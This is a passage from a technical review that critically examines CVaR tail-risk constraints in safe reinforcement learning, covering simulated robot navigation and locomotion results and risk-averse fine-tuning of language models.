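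The condition is that some policy must meet the modified constraint with room to spare, at the best $t$ and at every value in a range around it. Outside that range, this can easily fail. For instance, if $t$ exceeds the budget per step, no policy can meet the constraint, because the modified cost is never below $t$. Nobody knows the right range in advance, so Lee and colleagues search over all possible values and suggest a sensible starting guess. Whether the gap is zero without this condition is an open question.

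They criticise Chow and colleagues for not showing how the relaxed problem relates to the original one. The criticism is fair about the best achievable reward, but the two papers constrain different quantities. The new theorem does not establish that relationship for the CVaR of an episode's total cost, which is what the hospital cares about.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Chow and colleagues prove that their trajectory method converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a maximum episode length, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, at least one policy strictly within the budget, and step sizes that shrink at the right relative rates. A locally optimal policy can still be useless. For example, keeping a delivery robot parked in the loading bay may be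 locally optimal if small changes to the policy never produce a complete delivery.

Lee and colleagues show that even with a policy solver that makes errors, as PPO does, the outer loop reaches a nearly stationary point, where small changes to $t$ no longer help much. If the solver's errors do not shrink, the result can stay some distance from a true stationary point however long training runs. With noisy data, their upper bound on the number of iterations grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ could take up to 256 times as many. Each iteration trains a policy almost to completion. The theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, whereas a developer would normally keep the last one or the best. Yang and colleagues state that they have no proof that WCSAC converges.

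None of these theorems proves that a particular trained network satisfies the constraint. Convergence with probability 1 relies on unlimited deliveries, which would eventually include any number of collisions, but a real training run ends. If the robot followed policy A for 10,000 deliveries, there would be a 37% chance that it never hit anyone. In that case, the algorithm would have received the same costs as if collisions were impossible. Whichever algorithm trained the robot, the hospital would still have to freeze the policy and then run the roughly 300,000 collision-free deliveries that its limit requires.

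## Results in simulated control tasks

Most tests of tail constraints use Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a simple robot must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding hazards. In its locomotion tasks, a simulated body such as HalfCheetah or Hopper earns reward for running but incurs a cost on every step above a speed limit. Names like PointGoal1 combine the robot (Point), the task (Goal) and the difficulty (1).

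Tetteh and Fleming used these tasks to measure how large the tail is after ordinary training and to test whether stricter methods can shrink it without ruining performance. They ran each trained policy deterministically for 100 episodes, with a new layout for each navigation episode. They estimated CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ by averaging the ten highest episode costs, and called a policy tail-safe if this average was at most 25, the same budget as for the mean.

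### The tail after expected-cost training

They first evaluated five standard algorithms. Three (SAC-Lag, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag) add a multiplier to a general training method. The other two are CPO, which is Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, and FOCOPS, which simplifies CPO.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
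| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But the mean cost also exceeds the budget in eight of the nine rows, so the mean alone would have been enough to reject them. The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, which has a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139, but its return is about a ninth of the best. In a later comparison, SAC-Lag had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76 on PointPush1, with a return of zero.

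In these comparisons, the navigation policies that passed the mean test but failed the tail test made almost no progress on the task. The policies that did the task well failed both tests. Replacing the mean with CVaR does not by itself make training enforce the constraint.

### Stricter constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter methods in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1. They ran each configuration once.

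- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In one version, the policy pursues reward only where the prediction is favourable and tries to reduce danger everywhere else.
- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The policy observes how much of the episode's budget is left. Once the budget is spent, a penalty replaces the reward on every step.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The multiplier follows either the CVaR of the last ten training episodes or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With ten episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is simply the cost of the single worst episode, so this signal is very noisy.
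- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** The policy pays a penalty for the CVaR that a quantile critic predicts.

All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with almost no penalty kept a high return, and their mean costs were far above 25. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every level of strictness and CVaR was between 200 and 420. Although there were 38 runs, the evidence is limited because only 17 policies, all on PointGoal1, went through the standard 100-episode evaluation.

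Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing cost also discourages the task. This could explain the lost return but not the remaining harm. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that parked outside them would be tail-safe with a return of zero, but the stricter methods did not find even this policy. A robot that collects hundreds of violations without getting closer to its goal has probably drifted into a hazard and stayed there. Plots of 40 further episodes per task are consistent with this explanation, since the worst navigation episodes built up their cost over long stretches. The results therefore show that these methods failed to train a safe policy within a million steps per run, but not that the task makes one impossible.

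### Locomotion

The results differ in locomotion tasks, where Tetteh and Fleming tested their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, which combines two existing ideas. It penalises the policy for predicted CVaR, calculated from the worst quarter of the predicted costs, with a fixed multiplier that they chose for each task. During training, it also explores optimistically by shifting its actions towards those that might turn out better than currently estimated.

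OQ-SAC was tail-safe in all three training runs on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d, where the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. On the four navigation tasks in the same comparison, none of OQ-SAC, SAC-Lag or PPO-Lag was tail-safe. Their tail costs ranged from 76 to 475, and no mean return exceeded 8.

The most informative results come from removing parts of OQ-SAC.

| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: CVaR | Hopper: return | Hopper: CVaR |
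|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC with a penalty on the mean only | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| OQ-SAC without optimistic exploration | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |
| WCSAC (normal formula for CVaR) | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |
| SAC-Lag | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |

A tail penalty was neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe tail. The version that penalised only the mean was as safe in the tail as the full algorithm, and it had higher returns on Hopper. The HalfCheetah returns are not comparable because the full algorithm trained for half as long. WCSAC models the tail but had the worst tail on Hopper.

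The size of the cost multiplier may matter more than the cost measure it is applied to. OQ-SAC and its variants used a multiplier of 25 on HalfCheetah and 30 on Hopper, while WCSAC used 5 on every task. When Tetteh and Fleming tried seven multipliers for OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah, several kept tail cost at a safe level with a return near 2,900. Part of the advantage over SAC-Lag could therefore come from setting the multiplier by hand instead of letting training adjust it.

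Lowering the budget for the mean also made some policies tail-safe. With a budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lag was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 1,693, and with a budget of 5 it was tail-safe on Hopper with a return of 1,000. PPO-Lag was also tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5, but no budget tested was low enough on HalfCheetah. A mean of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, so the budgets that worked were looser than the guarantee requires. Each result comes from one training run.

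The earlier example of a mean cost of 20 with a CVaR of 204 came from OQ-SAC on PointPush1. The CVaR there is about ten times the mean, which is about the highest ratio possible at $\alpha=0.1$, so for a policy like this a mean budget of 2.5 is practically the same constraint as a CVaR budget of 25.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming propose that training can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and high in return are frequent. They ran OQ-SAC policies for another 200 episodes each. Every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes stayed within budget, with median returns above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

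Half of this account follows from the definition of a safe tail. If the ten worst episodes in 100 have an average cost of at most 25, the lowest-cost episode of those ten must also be within that budget, as must the other 90. At least 91 episodes are therefore within budget, and a policy with a high mean return will usually earn most of it in those episodes. This does not explain why training finds a safe and useful policy in locomotion but not in navigation. One plausible reason is that a speed limit is the same in every episode and compliance depends only on the robot's own movement, so a policy can learn to run just below the limit. A navigation robot has to find a new way around the hazards in each episode.

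To test the idea within one task, they changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

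The results for one, four and eight hazards fit the account, since safe episodes become rarer and the tail grows with more hazards. But with one hazard, the tail was over budget even though 90% of episodes were safe and earned as much as the unsafe ones. The one-hazard policy is also the paper's clearest example of good performance with an acceptable mean cost and an unsafe tail. Its mean cost, inferred from the table, was at most 26.6 and probably much lower. With two hazards, even more episodes were safe, but the six unsafe episodes had an average cost of at least 177.

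Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Most results rest on three training runs, and each CVaR estimate rests on ten episodes. In every locomotion task, at least one method controlled the tail, but no method did so in any navigation task. Any other difference between the two kinds of task could therefore explain the outcome.

### Navigation with longer training

Two earlier studies had more success in navigation. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced ORAC, the algorithm from which OQ-SAC descends, in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a robot trained to avoid tail risk explores too little and learns a poor policy. ORAC therefore trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It chooses which actions to try using a reward estimate above the critics' average and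 a tail-cost estimate below it.

The tests used PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, which allows violations on the same share of steps as a budget of 25 in 1,000-step episodes. Each method had ten training runs of five million steps each, and each trained policy ran for 100 episodes.

| Method and tail fraction in training | PointGoal1: reward | Mean cost | CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ | PointButton1: reward | Mean cost | CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ |
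|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag (mean) | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC brought the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the budget while earning about 7% less reward than SAC-Lag. The worst tenth can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter, so ORAC's CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ was at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. In Tetteh and Fleming's first comparison on this task, the smallest tail cost was 4.4 times the budget. Tail cost in navigation is therefore easier to reduce than their results suggest. Longer training can't fully explain the difference, because SAC-Lag also trained for five million steps here and still exceeded its mean budget by half.

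However, the tail methods ended with a mean cost of 4 or 5, and McCarthy and colleagues did not run the obvious control, SAC-Lag with a mean budget that low. They also describe ORAC's reward of 11.2 on PointButton1 as significantly higher than WCSAC's 10.1, although the standard deviations between training runs are above 3. Changing how WCSAC estimated CVaR had a larger effect than adding optimism. With a tail fraction of 0.5 on PointButton1, replacing the original estimate with one based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula cut CVaR from 25.8 to 13.0. In the main runs at the same setting, ORAC lowered it from 11.9 to 9.6. That gain seems fragile, since CVaR rose above 10 at all four other degrees of optimism that McCarthy and colleagues tried.

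Lee and colleagues trained PPO with their per-step constraint for five to ten million steps on the Point robot's level-1 tasks. The figures are means over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, unconstrained PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
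| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A mean cost of zero means that none of the ten episodes incurred any cost, and on the Goal task the robot still earned 62% of the unconstrained reward. But ten episodes are weak evidence about the tail, because a policy that incurs some cost in a quarter of its episodes has about a 6% chance of incurring none in ten. The result is also weak evidence about CVaR in particular, because with step costs of 0 or 1 the constraint acts as a limit on the mean when violations are rare.

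The locomotion tests by Lee and colleagues are more distinctive because they constrained the CVaR of the robot's speed instead of a yes-or-no violation. After training, the threshold $t$ matched the intended quantile of the speeds recorded over 100 episodes, as the theory predicts, and the rewards became steadier. Training took up to 18 million steps and required careful tuning of the step sizes. The tests compared the method only with unconstrained PPO, so they do not show what benefit the tail constraint has over a limit on average speed.

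### A robot among obstacles

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, tested a CVaR constraint on a wheeled robot that crosses a 10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Their method, VIA, uses a quantile critic and requires CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ to be at most 10. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds a cost of 1, and a distance below 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. They trained each method five times and evaluated it on ten routes.

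They also checked how each policy would react to small sensor errors. For every state along a recorded route, a verification tool computed bounds on the actions the policy could choose if each sensor reading were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine actions within these bounds and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision.

| Method | Constraint | Reached the goal | Collided | Mean cost | States judged safe |
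|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lag | Mean | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Mean | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

He and colleagues credit the CVaR constraint for VIA's lead. The table gives only mixed support, because the other two CVaR methods collided more often than RCPO, which constrains the mean. Across ten routes and five training runs, VIA and RCPO differ by about one collision. Better evidence comes from changing the tail fraction within VIA. Its collision rate was 12.0% when it constrained the worst 90% of episodes, 10.0% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst tenth. However, a smaller tail fraction with the same budget is a stricter constraint, and He and colleagues did not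 test whether a lower budget for the worst 90% would have done as well.

VIA's multiplier rises when the estimated VaR plus the mean cost exceeds the budget, so it does not respond to CVaR either. For example, if one episode in 20 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, VaR is 0 and the mean is 5. Their sum is within the budget of 10, although CVaR is 50. The paper does not report the CVaR of the trained policies, so it is unknown whether they met VIA's constraint.

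He and colleagues argue that their check of sensor errors reveals risks that the mean cost does not show, since RCPO has a lower mean cost than VIA but fewer states judged safe. However, unconstrained TD3 has the second-highest share of states judged safe, even though it collided in 15% of its trials. When they ran VIA on a physical robot for 500 trials, the share of states judged safe barely changed, at 99.2%, but the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%.

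### Many violations or one severe event

The cost function in this arena can assign a lower cost to a crash than to a slow pass near an obstacle. A robot that drives straight at an obstacle might spend two steps inside the half-metre zone before the collision ends the episode, for a total cost of about 3. One that passes an obstacle slowly at 45 centimetres for 20 steps has a cost of 20. A robot that crashed head-on in every episode would therefore have a CVaR of about 3, well within the budget.

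Safety-Gymnasium has a similar limitation, because its costs count violations regardless of their force. No single event can add more than a few units to an episode's total, so a CVaR of 455 means that the worst episodes contained hundreds of violations each. A policy that struck one object very hard in every episode could have a CVaR of 1. These results are relevant to the complaint that the mean ignores how harm is spread over episodes, but they do not show whether a tail constraint gives priority to severe harm.

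Nor would 100 episodes per policy reliably reveal a rare catastrophe, even if the cost function did record it.

McCarthy and colleagues report two tests with graded costs. In one, a controller keeps a building at a comfortable temperature for a simulated month with random power cuts, and the cost budget of 720 allows a deviation of one degree in each of 720 steps. ORAC, constrained on the worst 5% of months, had a mean cost of 629.6 and a CVaR of 702.8, compared with 772.6 and 861.2 for SAC-Lag. CVaR was only about 12% above the mean for both methods, because each month's cost is summed over so many steps that bad and ordinary months have similar totals, so here too the tail constraint acted much like a lower budget for the mean.

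The other test, GuardedMaze, most resembles the choice between policies A and B. A robot can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. With a guard present 10% of the time, the short path has a mean cost of $0.9\times2+0.1\times20=3.8$. This is less than the long path's 4, so no budget on the mean could exclude the short path and allow the long one. A CVaR budget of 5 does so, because the CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is 20 for the short path and 4 for the long one.

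SAC-Lag took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC learned the long path in three runs and ORAC in eight, with the help of a small bonus reward along the way. When the guard was there 15% of the time, WCSAC succeeded in six runs and ORAC in ten. In its failed runs, WCSAC often took neither path. A tail constraint can therefore make a robot avoid an uncommon severe cost that a mean constraint allows, but learning became less reliable as the severe cost became rarer. The severe outcome in this maze was only ten times as bad as the mild one and happened at least a thousand times as often as policy A's collisions.

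## Results in language-model fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that get high scores from a network trained on human judgements. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changes this method so that the model learns mainly from its lowest-scoring responses. The modified method uses CVaR as the objective instead of a constraint, so there is no cost budget, and a single score has to cover every desired quality of a response.

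Each training step draws a batch of prompts and generates a response to each. At first, the model learns from the whole batch. The algorithm then gradually drops the highest-scoring responses until only a fraction $\alpha$ remains, between 0.2 and 0.4 in the sensitivity tests. Without this gradual start, the model would have too few good responses to learn from. The remaining responses form the tail, which is taken over prompts and responses together, so it tends to contain many responses to hostile prompts.

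In one task, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to finish film reviews on a positive note. For the reviews with the most negative openings, its average sentiment score (higher is better) was −1.16 after standard RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three training runs. The gains were smaller but more consistent on two tasks that penalised toxic text, where scores rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, with standard deviations below 0.1.

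Chaudhary and colleagues selected the worst prompts by scoring the prompts themselves, then averaged the scores of the responses. Training optimised a different tail from the one tested, and the test would miss a rare toxic response to a friendly prompt. Their method also beat standard RLHF over all prompts, and lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward on 5,000 film-review samples from 1.57 to 1.76. If training on the tail also improves the average, much of the benefit probably comes from extra practice on hard prompts rather than from trading some average performance for a safer tail.

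### A required improvement over a reference model

Chittepu and colleagues make the tail a constraint in their 2026 method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). RAD maximises helpfulness, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and requires costs to improve on the reference model's by a set amount:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(q_{\text{ref}}(u)-q_{\text{new}}(u)\big)_+\,du\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

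Here $q_{\text{ref}}(u)$ and $q_{\text{new}}(u)$ are the reference and new models' costs at quantile $u$, pooled over all prompts and responses. The weight on that quantile is $w(u)$, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. If no quantile gets worse, the left-hand side equals the reduction in the spectral risk measure, such as CVaR, that has those weights.

If some quantiles get worse, a model with a more dangerous tail can satisfy the constraint even with CVaR weights, just as policy A did as a replacement for B. Suppose the worst 10% of the reference model's responses all score 20. In the new model's worst 10%, half score 0 and half score 50. The improvement is $0.5\times20=10$, which meets a target of $\kappa=10$, but CVaR has risen from 20 to 25.

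The constraint is also relative to the reference model. If the reference model's CVaR is 30, a reduction of 10 still leaves the fine-tuned model's CVaR at 20, whereas an ordinary CVaR budget would set a ceiling that doesn't depend on the reference.

During training, RAD computes the cost quantiles of a batch of scored responses and gives each response a bonus for every improved quantile at or above its cost. The exact formula for how a quantile changes with the policy divides by the density of costs at that quantile. Chittepu and colleagues leave this density out because it is unknown.

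This simplification makes the bonus depend on a response's rank rather than the size of its cost. With CVaR weights, if the whole tail has improved, a response outside the worst tenth earns the full bonus, one in the middle of the tail earns about half, and the worst one earns almost nothing, whether it scores 15 or 150. Only the multiplier depends on the size of the costs, because it follows the measured improvement. This may not matter much for a learned cost model, whose scores reflect agreement among annotators more than damage. But if a cost function measured severity properly, the policy update would discard the information that CVaR is supposed to use.

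### RAD compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it to follow instructions and used the result as the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. Safe RLHF, the expected-cost method of Dai and colleagues, used the same reward and cost models. The reference model had a mean cost of about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a budget of −10 to match RAD's target of $\kappa=10$.

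RAD was trained three times with each of seven weightings. All except equal weights, VaR and CVaR rise smoothly towards the worst responses, including the Wang weighting, which comes from insurance pricing. For the last column of the table, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Method | Responses the cost model judged safe | Wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
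|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

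The same cost model guided training and classified responses as safe or unsafe. Training can exploit a cost model's mistakes, so the rise from 93% to 97% may partly reflect the CVaR version learning to produce responses that the cost model wrongly classifies as safe. The cost model also learned only from comparisons, without harm labels to set its boundary between safe and unsafe.

On this cost model's scale, the CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost. Chittepu and colleagues report the differences in arbitrary units, but the two methods' reductions from the reference model can still be compared. The CVaR version's reduction in mean cost was about 92% of Safe RLHF's, and its reduction in tail cost was about 1.7 times Safe RLHF's. This is good evidence that the weighting works as intended, because it shifted the reduction towards the worst responses. It also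 shows that the tail improved on the reference model's, since this measurement, unlike the constraint, subtracts cost increases at some quantiles from the reductions at others.

However, RAD with equal weights is a cleaner baseline for the CVaR version than Safe RLHF, because it uses the same training method and differs only in the weighting. Safe RLHF trains with PPO and a critic, while RAD uses REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic. With equal weights, RAD gave safe responses 92% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, so the CVaR version's lead over it is about one standard deviation. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models produce more safe responses than the baselines, but the versions with equal weights and VaR weights did not beat Safe RLHF.

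The HarmBench result gives very little support to CVaR in particular. CVaR's wins exceed its losses by 3.7 percentage points, but the standard deviations between runs were 7.8 for wins and 6.6 for losses. The power weighting, which puts more weight on the worst responses but still gives some to milder ones, did better, with a lead of 9.7 points and standard deviations below 3. This is promising, but with seven weightings and three runs each, one of them could easily look good by luck.

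Win rates are also a poor measure of severity. A model loses a comparison whether its response is slightly ruder than the other model's or contains a usable recipe for poison.

The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether Safe RLHF with a lower mean budget could have reached the same tail cost with a similar loss of helpfulness. This comparison matters more here than in the hospital case, because the learned costs have no known minimum and no formula gives a mean budget that would guarantee the same tail cost.

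### Choosing the tail fraction after training

RAD's developers must fix the weights before training. By contrast, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model that accepts $\alpha$ as an input, so a medical service could choose a small value and a creative-writing service a larger one. CVaR is again the objective rather than a constraint.

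Their objective takes the CVaR over possible responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts, so it catches occasional failures on any prompt better than constant failures on a few. They attribute the same objective to Chaudhary and colleagues, whose algorithm instead ranks responses to different prompts against each other.

A small network uses $\alpha$ to mix five sets of extra parameters in the model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. Another network predicts the threshold $t$ from the prompt and $\alpha$. Training then follows the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

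The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it at tail fractions $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between. The table gives results for prompts from the Safe RLHF data. Each number is the average negated cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses, so higher is safer.

| Model | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.4$ | $\alpha=0.6$ | $\alpha=0.8$ |
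|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at $\alpha=0.9$ | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| A separate risk-averse model for each $\alpha$ | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Single model with adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model almost matches four separate ones. The gap was similarly small with an outside judge, Gemma 4 31B, which preferred the separate models in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on this task.

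But the model trained only at $\alpha=0.1$ does nearly as well in every column. At $\alpha=0.8$, it even scores higher than the model trained at 0.9, whose objective was more suitable. A user of the adjustable model would therefore gain almost nothing on this task by choosing a larger $\alpha$. This is unsurprising because the score measures only harmlessness, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages needless refusals. The expected trade-off did appear on film reviews. At $\alpha=0.8$, the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79 and the one trained at 0.9 scored 0.89, but the standard deviations were around 0.25.

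None of the models in these comparisons was trained to optimise the mean. The closest was trained at $\alpha=0.9$, so the results compare ways of controlling the tail but do not show that tail training beats ordinary training.

The tail also contains little harm. A score of 8.54 at $\alpha=0.2$ means that the worst fifth of responses has a mean cost of −8.54, far on the harmless side of zero. That average could include a few harmful responses, but the cost model classifies the typical response in this group as safe.

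### A tail over the next word

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a nested risk measure, such as nested CVaR, to the tokens (words or parts of words) of a response. Its method, RSA, treats harm as a constraint, as RAD does, and sets a harm budget. RSA trains the model first for helpfulness and then for safety. *Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang et al., 2025) also uses a nested measure, but it has no separate harm budget and limits only how far the model moves from its reference model.

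In RSA, the tail covers the possible continuations of a partly written response, which can make rare harm count for much more than it does under the CVaR of whole responses. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of $K$, and the model writes it only after three unlikely token choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. The probability of harm is 0.001, so the ordinary CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is $0.001K/0.1=0.01K$. If CVaR is instead applied at each token, the calculation starts from the last choice, where the CVaR is $K$ because the worst 10% of outcomes all have a cost of $K$. Repeating the calculation at the two earlier choices leaves it at $K$.

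If the harm depended on a single token with a probability of 0.001, nested CVaR would be only $0.01K$. Two equally likely harmful responses can therefore have nested CVaRs that differ by a factor of 100, depending on where the unlikely choices occur. This is a strange way to rank harms, because the user sees only the finished response.

Zhang and colleagues report that RSA keeps responses helpful and safe on several sets of harmful prompts and suppresses rare, high-impact responses. Even if it does, a developer can't determine from the nested budget how bad the worst 1% of responses will be, and would have to measure that separately.

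### High confidence in the mean

HC-RLHF, the 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues that tests a finished model on held-out prompts, guarantees only its mean cost. The training stage does respond to the spread of costs, however. To make a pass more likely, training uses a stricter constraint than the final test:

$$\text{mean cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation}\le d,$$

where $K$ depends on the sample sizes and the permitted failure rate. For example, with a batch of 64 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and a permitted failure rate of 10%, $K$ is about 0.69. This is close to the factor of 0.80 in the normal formula for CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, so training would act much like a mild CVaR constraint. With 6,400 responses in each batch, $K$ would fall to about 0.10 and most of this effect would disappear.

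Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. No run returned a model over the mean budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. But all 30 candidates passed the held-out test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were also run once each at five budgets between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF 46 times and more harmful 29 times. The margin was wider than that of RAD's CVaR version on HarmBench, although the base models, prompts and judges were different. A method can therefore do well in this kind of comparison without any guarantee about the tail.

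The guarantee assumes that the sample's average cost is roughly normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Rare severe costs can make the first assumption badly wrong. Suppose the hospital tests policy A on 1,000 deliveries and allows a 10% chance of error. In 90% of such tests, nobody gets hit, and the upper bound on the mean is about 0.32, below the true mean of 0.4. The bound would therefore be too low about 90% of the time, instead of at most 10%.

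Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality but requires a known maximum cost. For the same 1,000 deliveries and a maximum of 1,000, it would add a margin of about 34 to the sample mean. That bound is valid but far too loose to be useful for a budget of 0.5.

### How rare is the harm in these tests?

None of these experiments includes results for an event as rare and severe as policy A's collision, the kind of event usually used to argue for a tail measure. The film reviews contain no serious harm, and toxic text is common in the datasets that Chaudhary and colleagues used. The tests of RAD, RSA and HC-RLHF use prompts chosen because they tend to draw harmful responses.

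In the RAD experiments, the cost model judged 7% of Safe RLHF's responses unsafe, so the worst 10% includes every unsafe response and some safe ones. Lowering CVaR here means making a fairly common kind of harm less common or lowering its cost score. This is useful, but the argument for CVaR is about rare harms.

A catastrophic response that occurred once in 10,000 responses would have little effect on CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1. If the other responses in the tail had an average cost of 5, the catastrophe would need a cost of about 5,000 to account for half of the CVaR. That is about 500 times the budgets and improvement targets in the RAD and HC-RLHF experiments, which are around 10.

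Researchers could directly compare a CVaR constraint with a lower mean budget by training two equally helpful versions of a model, one under each. They could then sample both versions, drawing thousands of responses to each harmful request as Angell and colleagues did, and ask people who had no part in the training to rate how severe the harmful responses are.

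## One tail constraint or separate limits by severity

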